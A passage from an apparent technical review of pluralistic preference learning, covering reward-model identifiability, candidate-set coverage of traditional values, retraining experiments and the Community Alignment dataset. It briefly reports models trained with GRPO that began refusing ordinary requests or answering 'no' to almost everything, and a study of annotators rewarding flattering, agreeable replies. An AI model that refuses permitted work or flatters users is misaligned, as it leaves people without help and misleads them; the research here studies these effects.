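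$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (x_a - x_b)}}$$

The features enter only through the difference $x_a - x_b$. If two responses have the same amount of religious content, that component of the difference is zero, so the weight on religious content has no effect.

Suppose two people both give warmth a weight of 1, but one gives religious content a weight of 2 and the other −2. They compare two secular replies to the grieving user, with warmth scores of 2 and 1. Each picks the warmer reply with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, so no number of such comparisons would tell them apart. If the less warm reply is instead religious, with a score of 1 for religious content, the first person picks it 73% of the time and the second only 5%.

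When no pair in a dataset differs on a feature such as religion, every value of that feature's weight fits the data equally well. Training often includes a penalty on large weights, which sets this weight to zero, as if nobody cared about religion. A neural reward model has no separate weight for religion, but the data can leave its preferences about religion undetermined too. Two reward functions that assign the same reward difference to every pair in the data fit equally well, even if they score religious replies very differently. DPO has the same problem because it fits the same formula, using the change in a response's log-probability as the reward.

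Rare contrasts are a milder problem than missing ones. If the two responses in a pair differ by one unit on a feature and people choose each about equally often, $n$ such pairs estimate the feature's weight with a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.2 for 100 pairs. If 4% of responses are traditional, only $2 \times 0.04 \times 0.96$, or 7.7%, of random pairs contain exactly one traditional response, so the developer needs about 1,300 comparisons to get 100 useful ones. A large group of annotators can easily provide that many, but one annotator who makes 20 comparisons will see only one or two useful pairs, far too few to estimate her preference. Uniform candidate sets therefore do the most harm when a developer wants to learn the preferences of individuals or small groups.

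### How many responses a set would need

The earlier figure of 23 independent responses for 60% coverage of traditional values comes from solving the coverage formula for the number of responses $n$:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Here $C$ is the desired coverage and $p$ the probability that a response is traditional, about 0.04 in the results of Zhang and colleagues.

This arithmetic assumes the same $p$ for every prompt, which is unlikely. A request for help with a funeral presumably gets more traditional replies than a request for productivity hacks. Suppose that half of all prompts never get a traditional reply and the other half get one 8.5% of the time. Sets of four would still have the measured coverage of 15%, but sets of 23 would reach only 44%, and coverage could not exceed 50% however many replies were sampled. For the prompts where the model's rate is zero, the developer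 has to change how the model generates responses.

### Why training needs variation

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, calculate how much a model can gain from supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses. Their measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the trained model's response beats the original model's. Both responses in each training pair come from the original model. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that response $y$ beats a random response from that model. Its average is one half, since every comparison has one winner and one loser. Training on the winners multiplies the probability of each response by $2q(y)$, so the new model's win rate on a prompt is

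$$\mathbb{E}[2q(y) \cdot q(y)] = \frac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathrm{Var}[q(y)]$$

If the original model's responses are all equally attractive, the variance is zero and training gains nothing. If a share $p$ of the responses is traditional, and the annotator always prefers a traditional response to a non-traditional one but picks at random between two of the same kind, the win rate is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}p(1-p)$. This is 51.9% when 4% of responses are traditional and 62.5% when half are.

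Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even with an accurate reward model, reinforcement learning is slow if the rewards barely differ among the responses the language model is likely to write. If $V$ is the variance of those rewards at the start of training, averaged over prompts, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time tenfold.

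The theorem alone implies only a modest delay in learning traditional values. With a reward of 1 for traditional responses and 0 for others, the variance is $p(1-p)$. Reducing the share of traditional responses from 40% to 4% cuts the variance by a factor of about six, which raises the minimum training time by a factor of 1.8. Actual training can be much slower than the minimum. With GRPO, for instance, if 4% of responses are traditional, 85% of groups of four contain none, and the model can't learn to prefer traditional responses from those groups. Razin and colleagues assume exact gradients in their proofs, but they report that experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters agree with the theory.

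The variance in this result comes from the language model being trained, not from the preference dataset. A developer could therefore have a reward model that scores religious replies perfectly and still make little progress, because the language model rarely writes them.

### What near-duplicates do to a reward model

Besides providing less information, candidate sets full of similar responses can distort what a reward model learns from the contrasts that remain. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study this using the principle from voting theory that adding a copy of an existing candidate shouldn't change the winner. They prove that the standard way of fitting a Bradley-Terry reward fails an equivalent test for near-duplicate responses.

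This happens because the fitted rewards rank responses by their average win rate against all the others in the data. Suppose 100 people rank three replies to the grieving user: a religious one, a warm secular one and a practical secular one with a list of helplines.

| Ranking, best to worst | People |
|---|---|
| Religious, warm, practical | 25 |
| Warm, religious, practical | 25 |
| Warm, practical, religious | 15 |
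| Practical, religious, warm | 35 |

The religious reply beats the warm one 60% of the time and the practical one 50% of the time, for an average of 55%. The warm reply wins 40% and 65% of its comparisons, for an average of 52.5%, so the religious reply comes first. Adding a second list of helplines that everyone finds as good as the first lowers the religious reply's average to 53.3% and raises the warm reply's to 56.7%. The warm reply now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind and 60 people still prefer the religious reply to it.

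This distortion depends on disagreement between people. If everyone had the same weights and chose according to the Bradley-Terry model, enough data would recover those weights with or without duplicates. So the method is least reliable on prompts where people's values differ.

Procaccia and colleagues also show the effect in a small simulation. They had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and act as three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard method gave descriptions about romance the highest average reward, but when the researchers added near-duplicates to the data, descriptions about art received the highest. A modified method, which gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, produced about the same rewards with and without the near-duplicates. The researchers make no claim about how common such duplicates are in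 real datasets, and no people took part in the simulation. Reweighting also cannot help when the religious reply is missing, because it only changes the influence of responses already in the data.

### Retraining models on three kinds of candidate set

Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether the choice of candidates affects what a model can learn. They took the opening prompts of the conversations in PRISM and used 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. For each prompt they had candidates from three sources:

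- Llama 3.3 70B, with each response sampled independently at a temperature of one.
- The original PRISM responses, which came from 21 models, also at a temperature of one. These are older than the 21 models on the value map.
- Llama 3.3 70B again, this time with one request for four responses that represent diverse values.

GPT-4o then annotated the responses. To teach traditional values, for example, it labeled the most traditional response in each set as chosen and the others as rejected. Tied responses could get either label.

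The team used these data in four ways. In prompt steering, the model received ten prompts with their chosen responses as examples and no further training. The other three methods were supervised fine-tuning alone, followed by DPO, and followed by GRPO. The team applied each method to two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, once for each pole of the two value dimensions. The same judge compared each adapted model's responses to the test prompts with the original model's. The table gives the 70B model's win rates after DPO; a rate of 0.5 means no change.

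| Value taught | Independent responses, one model | Independent responses, 21 models | Diverse values requested, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 0.498 | 0.529 | 0.816 |
| Secular-rational | 0.510 | 0.519 | 0.640 |
| Survival | 0.581 | 0.600 | 0.852 |
| Self-expression | 0.590 | 0.615 | 0.871 |

The 70B model learned nothing about traditional values from one model's independent responses, and only a little about the other values. Using candidates from 21 models added at most three percentage points. Training on responses from a model asked for variety worked far better for all four values, including the two that models already express by default. The Bradley-Terry formula explains why, since a model can learn to prefer secular replies only if it also sees traditional replies that were rejected.

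Over all 32 combinations of value, method and model, the average win rate was 52% with candidates from a single model, 55% with candidates from 21 models and 71% with requested variety. The 21-model candidates had a larger effect on the rarer values. When the team fine-tuned models towards traditional or survival values, the three averages were 52%, 59% and 79%. On survival values, every model fine-tuned on the 21-model candidates won at least 60% of comparisons, with a standard error of about one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues describe the fine-tuning results from independent sampling as close to chance, which is too strong for these cases.

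They also call the gains from requested variety a Pareto improvement, meaning that some results get better and none gets worse. That is true in all 32 combinations compared with independent responses from the same model, but there is one exception compared with the 21-model candidates. When the team used examples in the prompt to steer the 8B model towards survival values, the win rate was 0.428 with requested variety and 0.494 with the 21-model candidates. Both are below 0.5, so the model expressed survival values less with the examples than without them.

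### Whether coverage explains the results

The earlier formula for fine-tuning on pairs extends easily to sets of four. Suppose that each response is either traditional or not, and that the judge picks a traditional one whenever it can. With $c$ as the coverage of the training sets and $p$ as the original model's share of traditional responses, the fine-tuned model should have a win rate of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{c - p}{2}$$

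For traditional values, the coverage figures for everyday prompts imply 56% for independent responses and 78% for requested variety. The 70B model reached 50% and 71% after supervised fine-tuning. For survival values, the expected figures are 61% and 72%, and the actual ones were 52% and 78%. This is only a rough check, since PRISM's prompts are different and the judge also responds to degrees of traditionalism. Still, the predicted gain for traditional values, 22 points, is close to the actual gain of 21.

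DPO's failure on traditional values, where its win rate was 0.498, is harder to explain by coverage alone. The team trained the model on 90% of the training prompts, or about 4,900. If 15% of the candidate sets for those prompts contained one traditional response, DPO had about 2,200 pairs comparing a traditional response with another kind. By the earlier rule, that would be enough to estimate a single weight with a standard error of about 0.04.

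Llama may write fewer traditional responses to PRISM's prompts than to everyday ones. The other 85% of the sets, in which the judge had to choose between nearly equivalent responses, may also have outweighed the useful ones. Another possible explanation is that the PRISM experiment selected the final version of the model by its training objective on held-out prompts. Zhang and Ranganath show that DPO can improve on this objective without raising the win rate, and they recommend selecting by win rate instead.

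In the GRPO runs, the judge scored new responses from the model being trained, so it could recognize a traditional response even if the dataset contained none. The dataset supplied only the data for initial fine-tuning and the responses to compare against. If GRPO failed on narrow data, it was more likely because the model seldom wrote anything the judge could reward, a problem Razin and colleagues identify.

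The GRPO runs also differed in how strongly the team penalized the model for moving away from its starting point. With weak penalties, some models trained on independent responses began to refuse requests, and those trained on the PRISM responses answered "no" to almost everything. The team therefore used stronger penalties for many of these runs, which could by itself have lowered their win rates. But the penalties were equal in four of the eight comparisons between the two single-model sources, and requested variety still won those by 6 to 32 percentage points.

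### What a single judge can and cannot test

The same GPT-4o judge picked the training responses and scored the results. Zhang and colleagues defend this by arguing that the experiment tests whether a model can learn the judge's preferences, whatever they are, from a given set of candidates. If it can't, the candidates are inadequate even if the judge misunderstands traditional values. This defends the negative result well, but it is a weaker defence of the claim that models learned traditional or survival values, which depends on the judge's accuracy. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, the judge matched the team's labels 85.8% of the time for the traditional dimension and 78.3% for the survival dimension. It might also give a model higher scores for announcing its values in every reply, which people might dislike.

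The experiment used no human choices, which probably made learning easier because the judge considered only one value dimension. A person who wants a religious reply also cares about its tone, length and accuracy, and may pick a better-written secular one. With human annotators, the gain from wider sets could well be smaller. The win rates also don't measure whether the retrained models remained useful. The 70B model trained with DPO towards self-expression values at first collapsed into counting or endless repetition, and the team had to strengthen the penalty to prevent this.

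The results for 21 models are harder to interpret because their source, PRISM, differed from the others in more than the number of models. Its responses were limited to 256 tokens and came from older models. The two single-model sources are easier to compare with each other because both used the same Llama model.

Each run also trained the model on one pole, as if everyone wanted the same thing, but real annotators disagree. If half of them give religious content a weight of 2 and the other half −2, the group splits evenly between a religious reply and an equally warm secular one, and a single reward model learns to give religion no weight. Procaccia and colleagues prove more generally that, with just two kinds of annotator and two responses, no method can always recover the average reward from pooled choices, even with unlimited data. Wider candidate sets make the disagreement visible, but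 a developer who wants to serve both groups also has to record who made each choice.

### When a model supplies its own candidates repeatedly

Developers often repeat the process, using the newly trained model to write the next round of candidates. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows theoretically that if the model trains only on the preferred responses, the average reward rises while the variance of the reward shrinks to zero. In the simplest version, with many candidates in each set, every round multiplies the probability of a response by a factor proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. If traditional responses start at 4% and have a reward 0.5 lower than secular ones, five rounds reduce their share to about 0.3%. The chance that a set of four independent responses includes a traditional one falls from 15% to 1.4%.

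That calculation uses one reward for everyone. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) let two groups with different preferences take turns, in random order, choosing responses. They prove that both groups' favourite responses can survive, in shares close to how often each group chooses. The result requires that the model writes both kinds at the start and that each group's reward favours its own kind clearly enough. If one group makes 30% of the choices, and each reward boosts the other group's favourites at most a tenth as much as its own, the first group's favourites end up as 22% to 33% of the responses. These guarantees apply to large candidate sets and assume that retraining reproduces the chosen responses exactly.

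With only four candidates, a minority can still disappear. Let a share $q$ of annotators always choose a traditional response if there is one, while the rest always choose a secular one if they can. If traditional responses have a share $a$ in one round, their share among the chosen responses is

$$a' = q\left(1-(1-a)^4\right) + (1-q)a^4$$

When $a$ is small, this is about $4qa$, so the share shrinks whenever the group makes up less than a quarter of annotators. With a group of 20%, traditional responses would fall from 4% to about 1% in five rounds. With a group of 30%, they would settle at about 12%. These figures are inferred from the model's assumptions, not measured in an experiment. The minority's preferences are underrepresented because its members can choose a traditional response only when the set contains one.

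Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured a related effect in practice. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO over four rounds, in which the model both wrote and judged the responses. The chosen and rejected responses became increasingly similar, which weakens DPO's training signal, and the gap between their quality scores shrank to a ninth of its original size. The researchers restored much of the gap by taking rejected responses from the initial model and chosen ones from a more advanced version. The study didn't measure values, and the old and new responses could both express secular values even when they differ in quality.

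Developers can also mix in data from outside the loop. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) cites earlier work in which real data stabilized repeated training and kept the model closer to the original distribution. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023), fresh data slowed the loss of variety but didn't stop it. That study measured variety by the number of edits needed to turn one text into another, so it concerns wording more than values. To keep traditional responses in the training data, developers would have to include them in the fresh data.

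Requesting diverse values in every round should work against the decline, because the minority would no longer depend on the model's default responses. If 60% of sets contained a traditional response each time, a group of 20% would choose a traditional response in about 12% of all sets, instead of 3% in the first round of independent sampling. This assumes that the retrained model can still write such responses on request after several rounds, which none of these studies tested. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) also prove in *The Alignment Game* that no loop that selects by Bradley-Terry choices can preserve diversity, give both parties equal influence and make the outcome independent of the model's starting point at the same time.

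## What the Community Alignment dataset contains and can test

In their retraining experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a judge model to pick the preferred responses. They also asked people to choose among replies a model had written to express diverse values, and published the choices as the Community Alignment dataset. It has far more data per person than PRISM, the closest earlier dataset, but is less useful for studying openly moral questions than its size suggests.

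### What PRISM could not show

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released PRISM in 2024. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and invited them to talk to language models about something that mattered to them or represented their values. In the first turn, the candidate replies came from a pool of 21 models. In later turns, they all came from the model whose reply the person had preferred, so people probably had less variety to choose from as a conversation went on.

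PRISM records who made each choice, which makes it possible to study individuals. Anthropic's older HH-RLHF dataset doesn't record this, although 28 of its 115 annotators made most of the choices. But PRISM has little data on each person. The median participant had six conversations and made 19 choices. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which builds reward models for individual users, kept every PRISM conversation it could because each user had so few. The participants were also less varied than the number of countries implies. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that over 65% were white and more than 40% came from the United States or Britain.

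No two PRISM participants judged the same replies, so *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of annotators, had to leave the dataset out. *PEBS* (2026) trained a reward model on the pooled choices of about 1,100 PRISM participants and tested it on 278 others. The model predicted the preferred response in 64% of pairs, compared with 50% by guessing. Without several people judging the same replies, nobody can tell how many of the errors come from differences in taste and how many from a poor model.

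### Building the dataset

Zhang and colleagues hired 3,603 annotators through a data-labelling company, at $28 to $90 an hour. The annotators lived in the same five countries as the 15,000 people surveyed earlier in a separate study. The first wave ran from 10 April to 5 May 2025. It left some groups underrepresented, so the team recruited more of them in a second wave from 19 September to 7 October.

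| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Conversations held by the median annotator | Not known | 6 | 26 |
| Choices made by the median annotator | Not known | 19 | 67 |
| People judging the same prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Written reasons | None | For a whole conversation | For 44% of comparisons |

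Annotators started with prompts the team had prepared and then moved on to their own. A conversation lasted two to four turns, and in each turn the annotator picked one of four replies. Annotators wrote every prompt after the first turn themselves, so only opening turns have shared prompts.

Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the candidates. In the first turn, it wrote three replies together in response to a request for diverse values, and the fourth was its default reply. In later turns, it wrote all four together. Sets of four diverse replies had reached 60% coverage of traditional values on the survey's everyday prompts. Coverage may be somewhat lower in the first turns, where only three replies were written to be diverse. If asking for three replies works like asking for four and dropping one at random, at least three-quarters of the sets with a traditional reply would still have one, and coverage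 would be at least 45%.

The request also had a new instruction not to begin with phrases like "As a X" or "From Y perspective", which should prevent openings such as "As someone who values productivity". A reply can still be a caricature without such a label. A separate instruction told the model to keep its default reply short, while the request for diverse values didn't mention length. Someone who picked the default may therefore have liked its brevity more than its values.

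Using one model limited what annotators could choose. If Llama never suggests leaving a career decision to one's parents, for example, the data can't show that anyone wanted that advice. The retraining experiment suggests that one model asked for variety is a better source than 21 models sampled independently. But it did not test asking several models for variety, which might have widened the choice further.

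To screen out careless annotators, the team included attention tests in the training phase. Only one reply in each test fitted the prompt. For example, an essay for a school science project appeared alongside a recipe, a joke and a text about booking a cruise. The team removed anyone who failed two or more of these tests, and in total removed more than 350 people who had failed several quality checks. The tests can identify people who don't read at all, but not those who pick the first reasonable reply.

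### What one comparison records

Each comparison in Community Alignment is one choice among four replies, so a three-turn conversation adds three comparisons. For training, a developer can turn each choice into three preference pairs by matching the chosen reply with each of the other three. The 233,319 choices would then become about 700,000 pairs. Treating these pairs as independent would overstate the evidence, because each choice produces three of them.

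The dataset also doesn't record how people would have ranked the three replies they rejected, which can mislead a reward model when people disagree. In the earlier invented example, 100 people rank a religious reply, a warm secular one and a practical one. Sixty prefer the religious reply to the warm one, but only 25 put the religious reply first, while 40 put the warm one first. The other 35 chose the practical reply, so their preference for the religious reply over the warm one would not be recorded. Pairs made from first choices alone would therefore contain 25 wins for the religious reply over the warm one and 40 losses, the reverse of what the majority prefers.

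The same gap limits one use Zhang and colleagues hope for. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research that treats combining annotators' preferences as a voting problem, and stresses that feedback data cover few of the possible comparisons. Community Alignment helps because many people vote on the same replies. But some voting rules, such as the Borda count, need each voter's full ranking, which researchers would have to estimate from first choices.

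### How far it covers moral preferences

Llama also wrote the prepared prompts, 1,146 of them in English, and professionals translated them into the other four languages. The 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators must therefore include the same prompt in several languages.

The instructions for generating these prompts excluded politics, human and civil rights, hate speech, misinformation, and physical, mental and emotional health, among other topics. The remaining uses included writing help, recommendations, planning, career advice, philosophical concepts and questions about AI. The team chose these uses partly because similar ones had divided people most in the survey, so people may disagree more on these prompts than on everyday requests in general.

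People's values can affect which reply they choose, even when the prompt asks for a wedding toast. But the shared prompts include few openly moral disputes, and a message like "I'm struggling with a loss" would probably count as a prompt about emotional health.

Annotators could raise political topics in the prompts they wrote themselves. Their instructions suggested politics, work, religion, family, relationships and culture as topics, and told them to rely only on their own opinion. But many people judged the same replies only for the prepared prompts, which don't cover politics. If an annotator asked about abortion, the dataset records which of four replies that person preferred, but not what nine other people would have chosen.

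The written reasons make it easier to separate moral preferences from other kinds. One annotator praised a reply for its "measured advice" and for recognizing that children develop at their own pace. A person who passes over a religious reply might explain that they aren't religious, or that they are but found it preachy, and the choice alone wouldn't show which. However, all annotators had to write their reasons in English, even those who read the replies in Hindi or Portuguese, so the explanations probably lost some nuance.

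### Who is missing

The team tried to match the sample to each country's generative AI users, who are younger on average than the population as a whole, but did not fully succeed. The table shows the whole sample by country, with the size of the balanced subset in the last column.

| Country | Annotators | Aged 55 or over | At most secondary education | Left-leaning / right-leaning | Balanced subset |
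|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 672 | 12% | 8% | 33% / 17% | 350 |
| France | 505 | 8% | 7% | 26% / 16% | 225 |
| Italy | 531 | 9% | 16% | 27% / 9% | 290 |
| Brazil | 703 | 8% | 17% | 36% / 20% | 575 |
| India | 1,192 | 4% | 15% | 18% / 18% | 775 |

Education was the hardest characteristic to balance. People who do this kind of work tend to be well educated, and the instructions were in English, which excluded people in France, Italy, Brazil and India who don't know English. Many people over 55 had trouble with the annotation software and needed help over video calls, so their work was often late or incomplete. In India, 69% of the annotators were men.

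Wightman and colleagues found that Europeans with less education were, on average, further from the models' shared position. If this also holds for preferences between replies, Community Alignment underrepresents some of the people whose preferences the models' default replies are least likely to satisfy.

To make the sample more representative, Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of 2,215 annotators that closely matches their targets for age, gender and ethnicity. Every group is within five percentage points of its target except people over 55 in France and Italy, who are within ten. Where official ethnicity figures were lacking, the team used substitutes such as immigration status. A second version, for research on individual preferences, keeps 1,850 people with at least ten conversations each.

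Neither version is balanced on education or politics. In the American subset of 350 annotators, about three-quarters had completed some form of post-secondary education. Small groups are also a problem, since the French subset contains only about 39 people over 55. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the subsets as fully representative.

### Whether people chose the more agreeable reply

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used the dataset to study flattery. Developers worry that models learn to agree with users because annotators reward agreement. The researchers had a language model rate how far each reply went along with the user's claim, from strong challenge to explicit endorsement, and compared preferred with rejected replies in three datasets. One came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between replies that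 usually come from two different models. They measured the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column, calculated from their figures, leaves out ties.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | More agreeable, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
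| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Community Alignment has the smallest gap because its candidate responses seldom differed in agreeableness, and when they did, people showed almost no preference for the more agreeable one. Ties in agreeableness explain only a small part of why the gap is small. If ties were as rare as in HH-RLHF, the gap would still be only about 3 points.

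At least three of the four replies in every set came from a request for diverse values, yet in 70% of pairs the two replies agreed with the user to the same degree. Varying the values in a set evidently doesn't vary everything people might care about.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also separated claims by type and by whether agreement was warranted. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The Community Alignment gap is too small to show that annotators preferred being corrected. The researchers reported any category with more than 100 pairs, and with 100 pairs and the usual share of ties, the standard error would be about 5.5 points.

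In another test, people chose the single most agreeable of the four replies in only 5.3% of Community Alignment's choices. This low figure could reflect chance, because people choosing at random would produce the same figure if only about one set in five had a single most agreeable reply.

The researchers suggest that representative annotators and more diverse candidate responses may reduce the reward for flattery. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Three of the researchers had helped create Community Alignment, and all the work took place at Meta.

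### Whether individual preferences can be learned

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. A dataset can't measure preferences about a feature that never differs between candidate responses, as with the missing religious reply. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks a text's numerical representation into features people can often interpret, such as informality or humour. Across seven datasets, a few features accounted for most of what less transparent models could predict about people's choices.

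Preferences differed between datasets. For instance, Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while annotators in PRISM and HH-RLHF disliked them. On Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues improved their predictions by giving each annotator individual weights on the more subjective features. This suggests that annotators differ in consistent ways, because weights fitted to careless choices would not help. It doesn't show that the differences are moral, since differences in taste for jokes could also improve the predictions.

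The amount of data per person is important for such work. Suppose one of four replies is traditional and an annotator has no preference about that, so she picks it a quarter of the time. Her weight on traditional values, estimated from $n$ such sets, has a standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{3}{4}}} \approx \frac{2.3}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The median annotator in Community Alignment has 67 sets. If half of them include one traditional reply, the error in the estimated weight is about 0.4, which is small enough to reliably tell apart the two people in the earlier example, whose weights on religious content were 2 and −2. The median PRISM participant has 19 sets. If 15% of those include one traditional reply, the error is about 1.4, which leaves considerable doubt when telling the same two people apart.

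*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) used both Community Alignment and PRISM. Its 200 English-language users from Community Alignment had a median of 225 preference pairs each, compared with 15 in PRISM. The paper cautions that if a method finds no individual differences in PRISM, the cause may be the small amount of data per user.

### Survey answers as an alternative source

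Agarwal and colleagues built PLURAL from survey answers, without asking anyone to choose between replies. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with a European counterpart. They then used language models to turn each person's answers into invented requests for advice, each with one reply that fits those answers and one that doesn't. This produced about 500,000 preference pairs. PLURAL covers more countries than Community Alignment, and each national sample is balanced on education as well as age and sex. But it assumes that a person's survey answers determine which chatbot reply they would prefer, a link that Zhang and colleagues considered too uncertain to rely on.

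Agarwal and colleagues trained a small Llama model on each dataset and compared the resulting models with national scores on nine cultural dimensions. Community Alignment moved the model moderately closer to India's scores but not to Brazil's, while PLURAL moved it closer to both. When people judged which model's replies were more typical of their country's values, they favoured the PLURAL model 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil, where the difference was not significant. These tests suit PLURAL better because they measure closeness to a national average, whereas the variation that Zhang and colleagues found, and wanted to capture, was mostly within countries.

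### Open questions the data could answer

Researchers could use the shared prompts to estimate the highest accuracy possible for a reward model that ignores individual differences. If ten people choose among the same four replies and their votes split 5, 3, 1 and 1, a model that makes one prediction for everyone can be right about at most five of them. Researchers could average this maximum over many prompts, correcting for the small number of votes on each. That would give an upper limit for results like the 64% on PRISM, if those were computed on Community Alignment's own prompts.

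Ten votes are too few to study a single prompt closely. A reply that 10% of people prefer would get no votes in $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of groups of ten. But ten is unusually many for a preference dataset, and the same annotators also judged many other prompts. MultiPref, a 2024 dataset that *Whose Gold?* analyses, has four judgements for each of 10,461 comparisons, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in describing Community Alignment as the first preference dataset with several annotators per prompt, apart from one devoted to safety.

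These repeated choices could help show whether the wider spread among people in earlier studies reflects stable views or carelessness. If someone picks traditional replies to prompts about careers, researchers can check whether that person also picks them for prompts about travel or writing. Researchers would first have to label the values in the replies, because the model received only a general request for diverse values.

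The first turns could also show whether replies written on request appeal to real people. Unlike the 15,000-person survey, Community Alignment compares the default with three replies that the researchers did not pick by hand. The written reasons may also show whether people who passed over a traditional reply objected to its values or to its style.

Developers also have to decide what to do when raters disagree. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender, with about three people per reply. The ratings differed in 85.3% of cases, but many of these disagreements were minor, since the figure counts even a one-point difference on a five-point scale. Training models on all the individual ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than training them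 on the majority's rating. Taking the majority's rating also leaves fewer training examples, which may explain part of the difference. Researchers could repeat the comparison with Community Alignment's shared prompts, using the same number of examples for both methods.

It will be harder to settle whether nationality matters more for some topics than for others. The country differences that Wightman and colleagues found came largely from questions about politics and institutions, which the shared prompts avoid. Zhang and colleagues also describe translating the prepared prompts but not the replies. If Llama wrote new replies in each language, French and Brazilian annotators chose from different replies to the same prompt, which could explain a difference in their choices. A new study could avoid both problems by taking annotators' own prompts about religion and politics, translating each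 prompt and its four replies, and showing them to ten more people in every country.
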